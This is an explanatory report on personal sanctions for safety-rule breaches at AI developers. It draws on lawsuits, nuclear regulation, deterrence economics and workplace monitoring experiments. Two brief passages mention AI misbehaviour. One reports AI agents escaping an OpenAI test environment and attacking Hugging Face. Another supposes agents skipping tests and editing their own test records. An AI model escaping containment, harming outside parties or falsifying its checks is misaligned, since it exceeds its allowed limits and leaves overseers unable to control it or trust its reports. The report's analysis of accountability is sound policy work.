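# Holding individual staff accountable for safety violations inside AI developers

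## What personal accountability for safety means at an AI developer

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train large artificial intelligence models and release them to the public. Most large developers have a safety policy, a set of written rules for testing, securing, monitoring and releasing their models. Part of it is usually public, in a document called a safety framework. Personal accountability means that a person who breaks these rules is penalized, as well as or instead of the company. These penalties, called personal sanctions, can include dismissal, lost pay, a fine, a ban from the industry or prison.

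Workplace researchers disagree about whether personal sanctions prevent later breaches, and about how much appeals, contracts and company payments weaken those sanctions. Almost nobody has collected systematic data on either question inside AI developers.

For example, a developer's policy might require testing whether a new model will help a user break into computer networks. The engineer responsible runs out of time before a Monday release and marks the test as complete without running it. The engineer's manager knows this and lets the model go out. The engineer has skipped a required step and left a false record, and the manager has allowed both. Someone above them may have set a release date that left no time for the test.

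Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT for months, died by suicide in April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, deliberately bypassed safety protocols to speed up the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o. Their lawyers told the court that Altman had moved up the deadline to compete with Google, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The Raines are also suing ten "John Doe" employees, the executives, managers and engineers who they say helped cut safety tests short and whose names they do not yet know.

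### Who can punish, and with what

The employer can penalize an engineer most directly, by issuing a warning, taking them off the project, withholding a bonus, or demoting or dismissing them. Some employers can also use clawbacks, which recover pay already awarded if misconduct later comes to light. For example, a manager who collected a launch bonus in March might have to return it in June, when an auditor finds that nobody ran a required test. Employers with safety rules often start with a mild penalty. Under Kansas State University's *Procedures Relating to Personnel Who Fail To Comply with Lab Safety Rules*, which apply in one of its physics laboratories, a first violation leads to a written notice that also describes the penalty for repeating it. Stanford wants its supervisors to make clear to every employee from the outset that ignoring safety practice can lead to termination.

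How freely an employer can discipline staff for a safety violation depends on the contract. Most US employment is at will, meaning either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. A developer could dismiss an at-will engineer who skipped a safety test and falsified the record on the day it found out, without a hearing. Union contracts usually require just cause instead, so the employer must prove the violation, investigate it fairly and keep the punishment proportionate. An engineer with that protection could object that four colleagues skipped the same test last year and got a warning.

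Procedural protections are rules that limit how an employer or regulator may punish someone, such as notice, hearings, standards of proof and appeals. Two kinds of appeal, labor arbitration and employment arbitration, are easily confused. Labor arbitration is a hearing under a union contract, in which a neutral arbitrator chosen by both sides can uphold, reduce or cancel discipline. The arbitrator might agree that an engineer faked a record but reduce the dismissal to a thirty-day suspension. Employment arbitration is a private process that an employer requires individual staff to use instead of going to court. An engineer who thinks the real reason for a dismissal was a safety complaint would have to argue that in private, without a jury. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for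 what it called a "breach of trust", but one of them believes the real reason was that they put safety first.

A regulator's strongest sanction is usually the power to bar someone from an industry. AI engineers hold no licence that an agency could revoke, but nuclear power shows how such a system can work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally cites the company for violations by its staff, and acts against unlicensed individuals mostly when their misconduct was deliberate. It can then send a notice of violation, which it normally posts on its website, or bar the person from all licensed work, normally for up to five years but permanently in significant cases. It seldom fines individuals, except for mishandling protected security information. These terms predate February 2026, when the NRC (2026) revised its guidance on individuals. The NRC's public list, *Escalated Enforcement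 Actions Issued to Individuals*, includes a notice of violation issued to one person in May 2025 for deliberate misconduct.

For AI developers, the closest thing is a Californian law, SB-53. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The company would pay the fine, and neither the engineer nor the manager in the example would owe anything.

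State attorneys general can also bring civil suits, and they have differed over whom to name. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman and five OpenAI entities as defendants. California sued in November 2026 over an incident that July, when AI agents (programs that act on their own) got out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, told reporters that the people who create and operate these machines must accept responsibility (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*), but the suit has so far named none of them. Its defendants are two OpenAI entities and a hundred "Does", placeholders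 for parties whom the state may identify later.

Prosecutors can seek criminal fines and prison sentences, but skipping a company's own test is not in itself a crime in the United States, so they would need something more, such as fraud or a lie to federal investigators. Some members of Congress want to expand criminal liability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill with a maximum of 20 years in prison for building "artificial superintelligence", according to *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026), a post on a personal blog. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The argument for this kind of liability in Law360's *Senate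 Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* is that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks, which leaves open how often individual employees would be prosecuted.

Prosecutors also hold staff accountable through their employers. Under a pilot program, the Justice Department required companies that settled with its Criminal Division to build compliance into their pay systems. Options included withholding bonuses from staff who fell short of compliance requirements, and disciplining both violators and the supervisors who knew about the violations.

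A private plaintiff, such as the Raine family, can ask for damages and court orders. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. A developer's own promises can help prove this, for example if it promised a safety test that nobody ran. *Catastrophic Liability (2025)*, a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, argues that companies that publicly commit to safety standards strengthen the case that reasonable care requires those standards. Even if the plaintiff wins, the individual may not pay, because of indemnification, a company's payment of its staff's legal costs or penalties. If a court orders a manager to pay $500,000 and the developer covers it, the manager may suffer stress and some damage to their reputation but doesn't bear the financial penalty.

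### How a sanction could prevent the next breach

Holding individuals accountable can prevent safety breaches in two ways. Deterrence works because people expect to be punished, as when the next engineer runs a test for fear of losing their job. Incapacitation removes a person from the position that would let them commit a breach. A dismissed manager cannot approve another release at that company, whether or not the dismissal frightened anyone else. The NRC's bans both deter and incapacitate to some extent.

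Deterrence depends on how likely a breach is to be punished (certainty) and how heavy the punishment is (severity). A developer that audits every test log and docks a week's pay for a breach has high certainty and low severity, while one that never audits but dismisses anyone it happens to catch has low certainty and high severity. Severity can jump sharply from one penalty to the next. ExchangeMonitor (2014), a nuclear industry trade publication, reported that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was considering bans of less than a year, partly because a longer ban could seriously damage a person's livelihood while a notice did far less harm.

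Multiplying certainty by severity gives the expected sanction: the chance that a punishment is imposed and survives appeal, times its cost to the person. With *p* for the chance that a breach leads to punishment, *s* for the chance that the punishment survives appeal, and *c* for its cost after any indemnity,

expected sanction = *p* × *s* × *c*.

Suppose that dismissal would cost an engineer $300,000 in pay and shares, and that one skipped test in twenty leads to dismissal. Without appeals, the expected penalty for skipping a test is 0.05 × $300,000, or $15,000. If arbitrators overturn half of all dismissals, it falls to $7,500. If skipping the test lets the engineer ship on time and earn a $20,000 bonus, the engineer comes out ahead either way, so abolishing appeals would not remove the incentive. Raising the dismissal rate to one in ten would remove it, provided the dismissals stood, because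 the expected penalty would then be $30,000. These numbers are invented, but any argument about appeals also needs some estimate of how often breaches are caught.

An appeal can only follow a finding. A sustained allegation is a complaint that an investigation has found to be true, as when server logs confirm that a test never ran. Many complaints are never sustained, so a count of appeals misses them.

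### Four kinds of conduct

The same missing test can have four different causes. An engineer may make an honest error, running the test on the wrong version of the model and reporting the result in good faith. The team may have drifted from the rule, so that the testing tool has been broken for months, everybody ticks the box anyway, and new staff learn to do the same. The engineer may knowingly breach a rule that is in force by faking the entry, even though the tool works. Or the engineer may report honestly that the test is unfinished, and a manager may decide to accept the risk and release the model anyway.

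Safety specialists have a scheme for much of this, called just culture, which the training company SafetyNow credits to the safety scholar James Reason. It calls for redesigning the system after human error, coaching people and examining the pressures on them after at-risk behavior, and disciplining reckless conduct. The NRC similarly does not typically act against an employee when poor training or inadequate procedures led to the violation. The federal rule on deliberate misconduct, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires an intentional act or omission and covers acts the person knows violate the employer's own procedures or policies. A rule like that would cover the faked entry but not the wrong model version. Drift is harder to classify, because everybody on the team knew the rule but nobody thought it was still in force.

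Risk acceptance fits the scheme badly because a manager may have every right to accept a risk. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another suit over GPT-4o, alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week. Whether that would breach policy depends on whether the policy left the decision to the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found that the frameworks often do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Most hedge major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". It is hard to punish a manager for exceeding a limit that nobody wrote down. The engineer's duty to run the test is easier to state, and so easier to enforce, which already tilts punishment toward the junior person. On paper, the NRC is harsher on senior people.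 An individual's place in the organization is one of its two main considerations, and a serious violation by someone with high responsibility starts at a five-year ban.

### Two rival claims

One claim is that people obey safety rules only when they answer for them personally, because shareholders pay the company's fines while the engineer still ships on time and the manager keeps the bonus. A commentator on JD Supra, a site for legal analysis, argues that the prospect of prosecution "can be too remote to dissuade bad actors", and that financial penalties at work for violators, and for supervisors who fail to rein them in, are meant to fill that gap. The Compliance Podcast Network's *The Week That Was in Compliance* quotes Justice Department guidance that publicizing discipline inside a company can be a valuable deterrent.

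The argument against holding individuals accountable is that blame falls on junior staff, leads people to hide information and lets the organization off. The log names the engineer but not the executive who set the deadline, and once the engineer has gone, the company can call the matter closed and keep the same schedule. A writer in Inspectioneering (2024), a trade magazine for industrial inspection, objects that the company paid to train the employee, and that dismissal gives another employer the benefit of what the employee just learned from the mistake. SafetyNow attributes much of aviation's improvement to reporting systems that encouraged people to disclose mistakes without automatic dismissal. Some who share these doubts would rather make the company pay. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants developers of the most dangerous AI systems to face strict liability, which means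 paying for harm even if nobody proves that anyone was at fault.

Few people on either side would punish an honest mistake or excuse a faked record. Much of the disagreement depends on how breaches come to light. If software flags every test that did not run, the company can punish without losing information. If only the engineer or a colleague can reveal a skipped test, staff learn from each dismissal to keep quiet. The chance of detection, *p*, then falls as the company raises the penalty, *c*, and the expected sanction can end up lower than before.

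### Why police and company officers

Because there is so little data from AI developers, the useful evidence comes from occupations where disciplinary cases have been recorded. Police departments discipline named individuals under written rules, and many of those individuals appeal. Researchers can use the resulting complaint files and arbitration awards to follow a case from the allegation to the final penalty, and to see whether and how an appeal changed the penalty.

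Police departments resemble AI companies only to a limited extent. Many US police officers have a union contract that requires just cause for discipline and provides for labor arbitration. As public employees, those past probation also generally have a constitutional right to some kind of hearing before dismissal. AI staff mostly work at will for private companies, without a union, so a high rate of reversals in police arbitration would be poor evidence about an engineer who has no such appeal. Police misconduct also tends to have a visible victim, who can complain and may have a video. The harm from a skipped test may be spread over millions of users, come months later, or never come, and anyone it does reach has no way of knowing which engineer was responsible.

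Company officers, or senior executives, are closer to AI developers' staff in other respects. They work in private companies under commercial pressure, courts and regulators can take action against them personally, and their employers often indemnify or insure them. Researchers can also compare the periods before and after changes in the law on officers' liability. But officers can set the schedule and can usually negotiate their own protection. They are a reasonable guide to how a chief executive like Altman might respond to a lawsuit, but a weaker guide to how the engineer with the unfinished test might respond. Much of the law that applies to officers also concerns money, where accounts provide a written record and investors can measure their losses.

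Selection effects distort both comparisons, because the observable cases differ from the rest. Arbitration records include only the officers who appealed. The problem is worse at AI developers, because outsiders rarely hear of a dismissal unless the dismissed person talks about it.

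## What economic theory predicts when individuals, companies or both are punished

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published 1968) gave economists their standard account of deterrence. In this account, a person breaks a rule when they expect to gain more from breaking it than from the alternatives, after allowing for the chance and severity of punishment. Offenders differ from other people only in the costs and benefits they face. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and traffic offences as well as robbery, so it extends easily to an engineer who is thinking of skipping a safety test.

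In the expected-sanction formula, *p*, the chance that a breach leads to punishment, is really two chances. Somebody has to notice the missing test (*d*), and an investigation then has to sustain the allegation (*f*). If *s* now stands for the share of the penalty that survives appeal, the formula becomes

expected sanction = *d* × *f* × *s* × *c*.

Suppose that skipping a test is worth $20,000 to an engineer. The developer detects one skipped test in ten, its investigators uphold 60% of those cases, and dismissal would cost the engineer $400,000. Without appeals, the expected sanction is 0.10 × 0.60 × $400,000, or $24,000, so the engineer runs the test. If appeals halve the penalty, the expected sanction falls to $12,000, so the engineer skips the test. To deter the engineer again, the developer would have to detect about 16.7% of skipped tests instead of 10%.

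In this invented example, appeals change the engineer's decision only if the developer detects between 8.3% and 16.7% of skipped tests. Below that range, the engineer skips the test even without appeals, and above it, the engineer runs the test even with them. People in a real company gain different amounts from a breach, so somebody is usually close to the point where appeals would change their decision. With detection at 10%, halving the penalty would change the decision only for people who gain between $12,000 and $24,000.

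The developer can also reduce what an employee gains by skipping a test. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) points out that pay based on short-run profits rewards profitable wrongdoing, especially if the individual is less likely than the company to suffer for it. If the developer holds back launch bonuses until an audit confirms that the tests were run, and the gain from skipping one falls to $5,000, even the halved sanction of $12,000 is enough to deter the employee.

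Deadlines weaken deterrence. An engineer who sees a 10% chance of dismissal for delaying the release gains another $40,000 by skipping the test, and the expected sanction of $24,000 is now far too small to deter them. Arlen and Kraakman make the same point about fraud, arguing that the threat of dismissal does little to deter people who expect to lose their jobs unless they cheat.

In the formula, certainty and severity are interchangeable, since doubling *d* has the same effect as doubling *c*. That holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a heavier penalty, while people who like it respond more to a higher chance of punishment. Judges commonly said that certainty matters more, which in Becker's model implies that offenders like risk, though a salaried engineer with a mortgage probably doesn't.

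Attitudes to risk also affect how much appeals weaken deterrence. If arbitrators overturned half of all dismissals, the engineer would face a 3% chance of losing $400,000. If they instead halved every penalty, the engineer would face a 6% chance of losing $200,000. The average loss is the same, but a cautious engineer would fear the larger, less likely loss more.

Catching people costs money, while a fine only transfers it. In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely harshly. But a person can lose only so much. If the developer detected only 1% of skipped tests, the penalty would have to exceed $3.3 million to deter the engineer in the example. Arlen and Kraakman add that combining rare detection with huge penalties can push cautious innocent people to plead guilty.

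### Why fining the company may not be enough

A company that has to pay for the harm its staff cause has a reason to discipline them itself, and it is often better placed to do so than a court. Kraakman's (1998) survey of this research, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, explains that an outsider may find it very expensive to work out which employee caused an accident. The company may be able to find the culprit, and if it can't, it can still improve its training or screening.

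Making a company pay for accidents may not make its employees careful, because an employer can take only a limited amount from an employee. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) give an example in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. An accident would do $500,000 of harm, and it has a 4% chance of happening if the employee is careless and a 1% chance if the employee takes care. Taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 in effort but cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is clearly worthwhile. The company pays for any harm, but it can't see whether the employee took care, and the most it can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Taking care therefore saves the employee an expected 3% of $32,000, a little under $1,000. That is less than the $2,000 of effort, so the employee is careless.

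Polinsky and Shavell then let the state fine the employee another $100,000. The state can collect more than the company because it can threaten to jail people who don't pay. Taking care now saves the employee 3% of about $133,000, or $4,000, so the employee takes care. The company must raise wages to compensate for the risk of the fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would also deduct the employee's fine from what the company owes. Otherwise the company would pay for part of the harm twice, once in damages and again in higher wages.

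In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company can be better off when its staff face personal fines, but only if the state can take more from an employee than the employer can. For an accident that does $1 million of harm and has a 1% chance of happening even with proper care, they calculate that an employee on ordinary pay would need $939,000 in assets within the employer's reach to have enough at stake.

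Some senior AI staff may hold shares worth more than that, and a developer that can cancel those shares can penalize them more heavily than the employer in the example could. But the harm from an industrial accident can be hundreds of times larger. Polinsky and Shavell mention the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Bhopal chemical disaster, where even the most senior executives had assets worth far less than the damage.

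According to Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (1997), dismissal is usually the worst penalty a misbehaving employee faces, and it hurts less if the person can easily find another job. This may matter a lot for AI engineers. If a rival developer hires a dismissed engineer within a week, the dismissal might cost the engineer $50,000 in lost shares instead of $400,000. The expected sanction is then only $3,000, and abolishing appeals would not change the engineer's decision.

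An employer can make dismissal more costly to employees by paying them more than the market rate. In Shavell's example, a nuclear plant operator who could earn $50,000 elsewhere gets $70,000, because the extra care the operator takes to keep the job saves the company more than $20,000 in expected liability. Shavell argues that companies tend to raise pay too little, because the extra pay is a cost to the company but only a transfer from society's point of view. The best salary for society in this example might be $120,000.

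Polinsky and Shavell would make the company pay for every accident, so that its prices reflect the harm it does, but would penalize an employee only for falling short of a set standard of care. Employees would have a strong reason to meet the standard, because those who did would face no penalty. If courts made no mistakes, the threat of prison would be enough and nobody would need to be imprisoned. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) likewise treat prison as a second-best option for cases where a person's assets are too small for a fine to work. But a fault-based rule requires somebody to observe how careful the employee was, which the company in the original example could not do.

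### When liability stops a company from looking

A fine on the company can also reduce the chance that anyone detects a breach. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified this problem, and Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with an example. Suppose that five employees break a rule if the company does no monitoring, and that each breach has a one in five chance of coming to light. The company then pays one fine on average. If it monitors, only three employees break the rule, but each breach has a one in two chance of coming to light, because the authorities may obtain what the company found. The company then pays one and a half fines on average, plus the cost of monitoring. It is therefore better off not monitoring, and raising the fine increases the difference.

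Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm might discourage it from monitoring. The fines in California's SB-53 could also discourage monitoring by AI developers, because a developer's own audit may be the best evidence that it violated its framework.

Arlen and Kraakman propose setting a high penalty and reducing it for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. Those companies would still pay for the harm, but not the extra penalty. This would also make a company's threat to investigate its employees more believable. Employees may doubt the threat if an investigation would only add to the company's liability, but they have more reason to believe it if the company must investigate to get the lower penalty.

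Arlen and Kornhauser argue in *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) that company liability threatens a penalty and also helps to set social and ethical norms that discourage individuals from misconduct. They add that neither effect works unless governments detect misconduct reliably.

### Gatekeepers and teams

A company can also make a breach harder to commit by requiring another person's approval. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented, even though they did not lead it or mainly profit from it. Examples include the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent client. At an AI developer, the gatekeeper might be a reviewer who must approve the safety tests before a release.

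Small penalties can be enough to deter gatekeepers. A reviewer with no launch bonus might gain the equivalent of only $2,000 from approving an untested model, through goodwill and a lighter week of work. If 10% of violations are detected and investigators uphold 60% of those cases, any penalty above about $33,000 would outweigh that gain. But Kraakman also points out that gatekeepers are ineffective when wrongdoers can easily bypass them. If the chief executive can overrule the reviewer or appoint a more compliant one, punishing the reviewer achieves little.

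Kraakman sees managers' personal liability mostly as a backup for when companies can't pay for the harm they cause. Companies that can pay usually insure or indemnify their managers. Polinsky and Shavell don't object to that protection, as long as the combined liability of the company and the employee equals the harm. Whoever buys the insurance then has to weigh the reduction in financial risk against the carelessness that insurance encourages.

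Penalties for individuals are harder to design when a whole team does the work. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies groups whose members can free-ride on each other's efforts. For example, ten engineers might equally share a bonus that depends on how well they test a model. Testing thoroughly costs each engineer $2,000 in effort and raises the bonus by $10,000, but the engineer receives only $1,000 of that. Each engineer therefore has a reason to slack, although all ten would be better off if they all tested thoroughly.

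One solution is to pay nobody if the result falls even slightly short of what full effort would produce. Any engineer who slacks then loses their whole share. But Rasmusen (1987) explains in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that after a poor result, the team would rather cancel the agreement and split the money. Somebody outside the team therefore has to keep the money, and Holmstrom sees this as an advantage of companies whose owners and workers are partly different people.

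Rasmusen showed that a team can motivate its members without an outsider to collect penalties, if the members dislike risk enough or have enough to lose. Under a "scapegoat" contract, a poor result means one randomly chosen member pays a large penalty, which the others share. Under a "massacre" contract, everyone except one random member is penalized. The massacre contract works whenever the scapegoat contract does, and sometimes when it doesn't. The randomness does no harm in the model because the threat of a penalty keeps everyone working, so the poor result never happens.

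Rasmusen's model assumes that the result depends only on effort, so it leaves out bad luck. Even a thoroughly tested AI model can do something that nobody anticipated. A developer that dismissed a random tester every time this happened would keep punishing careful people.

### The case against heavy personal penalties

People who fear a mistaken punishment may become too careful. Polinsky and Shavell warn that employees, especially those who dislike risk, may go beyond the required standard or avoid useful work that exposes them to blame. A tester who could lose everything over one missed flaw might demand six weeks of testing where two would find almost all of the problems. If the possible harm is very large, some people would welcome the extra four weeks. But a frightened tester may spend them on protecting themselves, for example with paperwork, instead of on the tests most likely to find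 a flaw.

Engineers may refuse testing jobs that carry a risk of wrongful punishment. Suppose a careful engineer on the testing team has a 2% chance each year of being wrongly dismissed, which would cost the engineer $400,000. The engineer would want at least $8,000 a year more than for a similar job without that risk. If the developer doesn't pay it, engineers with other options will choose to build models instead of testing them.

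Heavy penalties also discourage confession. An engineer who skipped a test last week faces an expected sanction of $24,000 for keeping quiet. If confessing leads to certain dismissal, it costs the engineer $400,000, so the engineer says nothing and the model goes untested. The developer could instead charge people who come forward $22,000, which is less than the expected sanction for silence but more than the $20,000 the engineer gained, so skipping the test still isn't worthwhile. Arlen and Kraakman cite work by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that supports this kind of discount, partly because people who dislike risk prefer a small certain penalty to a small chance of a large one.

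Punishing a minor breach very heavily leaves little room to punish a worse one more. If skipping a test already means dismissal, an engineer who has skipped one risks little more by faking the record, and faking it may prevent anyone from finding out. The developer could reserve dismissal for faking the record and take away only the bonus for a skipped test that the engineer reports.

### How an appeal can strengthen deterrence

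In a later lecture, Becker added that the state should also consider how likely it is to punish innocent people. Apart from being unfair, wrongful punishment weakens deterrence, because it lowers the reward for following the rules. An engineer deciding whether to run a test compares the expected penalty for skipping it with the expected penalty for running it. Only the difference between the two encourages them to comply:

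deterrent = (chance of punishment if guilty − chance of punishment if innocent) × *c*.

In the original example, an engineer who skips the test has a 6% chance of dismissal. Suppose that an engineer who runs the test has a 2% chance of dismissal anyway, because a server may lose the log or a manager may blame the wrong person. The difference is 4%, which is worth $16,000. That is less than the $20,000 gain, so the engineer skips the test. An appeal could make this better or worse:

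| | Chance of dismissal after skipping the test | Chance of dismissal after running it | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 6% | 2% | $16,000 |
| Appeal that overturns 1 in 20 justified dismissals and 3 in 4 wrongful ones | 5.7% | 0.5% | $20,800 |
| Appeal that overturns half of all dismissals, justified or not | 3% | 1% | $8,000 |

The accurate appeal makes running the test worthwhile again, even though it lets some guilty engineers keep their jobs. It also cuts the extra pay a careful engineer would want, from $8,000 to $2,000, for taking the job. The indiscriminate appeal halves the deterrent. Because a guilty engineer in this example is three times as likely to face dismissal as an innocent one, an appeal strengthens deterrence only if it is more than three times as likely to overturn a wrongful dismissal as a justified one.

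This affects how to read the reversal rates that researchers have measured in police arbitration. A high rate weakens deterrence if arbitrators are protecting guilty officers, but not if they are overturning departments' punishments of innocent ones.

### What is different about an AI developer

These models mostly assume that everybody knows what counts as a breach, but Stelling and colleagues found that AI developers' safety frameworks are often vague. This makes it harder to prove that a guilty person broke a rule and easier to accuse an innocent one. If investigators in the last example sustained 40% of cases instead of 60%, and wrongful dismissals stayed at 2%, the deterrent without appeals would drop from $16,000 to $8,000.

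Arlen and Kraakman note that uncertain standards lead companies to take the wrong precautions even if courts are right on average. They expect this problem to be worst when the precaution is human effort rather than equipment. At an AI developer, a log can show that an automated test ran, but it can't easily show that the people probing a model for dangerous behaviour tried hard. Arlen and Kraakman still think a poorly defined duty to monitor staff is better for policing than making the company pay for every breach, because the duty produces some monitoring.

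The harms could also be much rarer and larger than in most workplaces. Suppose a skipped test has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. If the developer punishes people only after disasters, the engineer's expected loss from dismissal is at most $40. If it punishes the skipped test itself, the expected loss is $24,000 again. The expected penalty only has to exceed the engineer's $20,000 gain, however large the disaster would be. Personal sanctions can therefore work even when nobody could pay for the harm, but only for breaches that someone can define and detect in advance.

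Polinsky and Shavell assume that the company can pay for whatever harm its staff cause. If a disaster would cost far more than the developer could pay, the developer itself has too little reason to prevent it or to discipline its staff. That strengthens the argument for holding senior managers personally liable as a backup. But a manager may also be able to pay only a tiny part of the damage, so the penalty would have to depend on what they approved rather than on how much harm followed.

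Becker also assumes that whoever breaks a rule minds being punished, but increasingly an AI agent may run the test and write the record. An agent has no salary or shares to lose. The closest parallel in this research is an employee with no assets, and economists would usually hold the employer liable for what that employee does. But Kraakman notes that liability is unlikely to reduce accidents if the person who bears it can't monitor the one doing the work. An engineer who supervises fifty agents and has time to read one log in a hundred can't prevent most of their mistakes, so dismissing that engineer after an agent skips a test would be close to punishing at random. It would make more sense to judge the engineer on decisions within their control, such as whether to let the agents edit their own test records.

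## Experiments on monitoring and punishing individual workers

Becker's model predicts that people break rules when they expect to get away with it. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested this on a company's telephone solicitors, who earned more if they reported more successful calls. Callers could easily invent successes, so the company checked by phoning back some of the people who had supposedly agreed. During the experiment it varied how often it checked, without telling the callers. They could notice the change only from how often the company flagged their false claims.

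Many callers invented more successes when checks became rarer, as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the change. The callers who cheated more in response tended to think the company treated its staff badly. The researchers randomly varied the checks but not how the company treated its staff, so it is hard to know whether resentment caused the cheating. People who are inclined to cheat may also be inclined to complain about their employer.

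If engineers are like these callers, a developer that cut its audits from one test in ten to one in fifty would tempt some of them to skip tests, while others would carry on as before. Appeals would also affect only some engineers, because a lower chance of losing one's job matters only to people who were weighing that chance.

### Electronic badges in hospitals

Hospital caregivers often wash their hands less than half the times they should, which can cause fatal infections. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) followed 71 units in 42 hospitals that adopted an electronic system for tracking hand-washing. More than 5,200 caregivers wore radio badges that recorded when they used a sanitizer dispenser, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. Managers could then see who was following the rule and could,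 in principle, hold individuals accountable.

The hospitals did not assign the badges at random, but units switched them on at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate the badges' effect from general trends, such as a public hygiene campaign. The data covered over 20 million hand-washing opportunities.

Hand-hygiene dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times a day per hospital bed when tracking began, an increase of about 60%. Workers without a badge did not change their habits, which suggests that being identifiable made the difference. The gains varied a lot. The largest was 180%, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment*. Staats and colleagues found that units that already washed their hands more often gained more from monitoring than units with worse habits. This implies that audits at an AI developer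 would help least on the teams that had drifted furthest from the rules.

Hand washing improved until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above its level before monitoring began. The researchers calculated that at this rate the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

After nine units stopped monitoring individuals, their hand washing fell below its level before the badges arrived. UCLA Anderson Review reports a fall of about a fifth, from 35 uses a day to 28.4, but it also gives 28.4 as the starting level for the main group, so one of those figures may be wrong. The researchers suspect that monitoring had crowded out the caregivers' own motivation, so little remained once the badges were gone. The nine units may also have been unusual to begin with. A hospital is more likely to abandon a system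 its staff dislike, and those staff might have washed their hands less anyway.

Some of the same researchers had found in an earlier study that caregivers washed their hands on 43% of the occasions that called for it at the start of a twelve-hour shift, and on 35% at the end. A nurse may have up to 100 such occasions in one shift. The threat of punishment has a limited effect on someone who is exhausted, probably including an engineer in the last week before a launch.

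### Is it better to catch more people or to punish them harder?

The hospital badges raised the chance of detection but left the penalty vague. Comparing certainty with severity requires varying both while keeping the expected penalty the same. Friesen (2009) did this with 139 students at the University of Queensland in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*.

The students first chose between safer and riskier lotteries, which showed how much they disliked risk. They then made 30 decisions about whether to comply with a regulation. In each round they received a profit and could either pay a known cost to comply, or pay nothing and risk an inspection and a fine. At the end, Friesen paid them according to what they had done in one randomly chosen round. The students earned about 30 Australian dollars on average, including money from the lotteries.

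More students complied when either the chance of inspection or the fine increased and the other stayed the same. Friesen then compared rounds in which a higher chance of inspection came with a smaller fine. For example, a 20% chance of a $20 fine and an 80% chance of a $5 fine both cost a violator $4 on average. When complying cost $5, 33% of students complied under the first and 17% under the second. In another set of rounds, where the expected fine was $8 and complying cost $13, compliance fell from 44% to 13% as inspections became more likely and fines smaller.

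Across all the rounds in which violating paid more on average than complying, raising the chance of inspection by one percentage point, while lowering the fine to keep the expected fine the same, made a student almost one percentage point less likely to comply. Becker's model predicts this for people who dislike risk, as 83% of the students did. Students who had chosen more of the safe lotteries were also more likely to comply.

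The pattern had exceptions. In the $4 example, a 40% chance of a $10 fine led 49% of students to comply, more than under either of the other arrangements. Of the ten comparisons Friesen made in rounds where violating paid better than complying, six showed a statistically significant change in the predicted direction, two showed no significant change and two went the other way. Confusion probably explains some of the exceptions, since about a third of the students made at least one clear mistake. When complying cost less than the expected fine, the balance between the likelihood of a fine and its size usually made no difference.

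If engineers are as cautious as these students, arbitrators who halve every penalty would weaken deterrence more than those who overturn half of all dismissals.

Criminologists have mostly reached the opposite conclusion, finding in crime data that the chance of punishment usually has a larger effect than its size. One explanation is that criminals like risk more than students do. Friesen cites an experiment by Block and Gerety (1995) in which prisoners and students played the same price-fixing game. The students responded more to bigger fines and the prisoners to more frequent detection. Friesen argues that students are the better guide to breaches of regulations, since many of them go on to become the managers who decide whether to comply.

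But other experiments with students suggest that the chance of being caught matters more than the size of the penalty. Nagin and Pogarsky (2003) found this for cheating. In another experiment, people reported their own scores on a five-minute quiz. With a 1% chance of a check, heavier penalties barely affected cheating, even among people who could lose their own money. More frequent checks brought reported scores closer to the honest level. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) fairly describe the experimental evidence as mixed.

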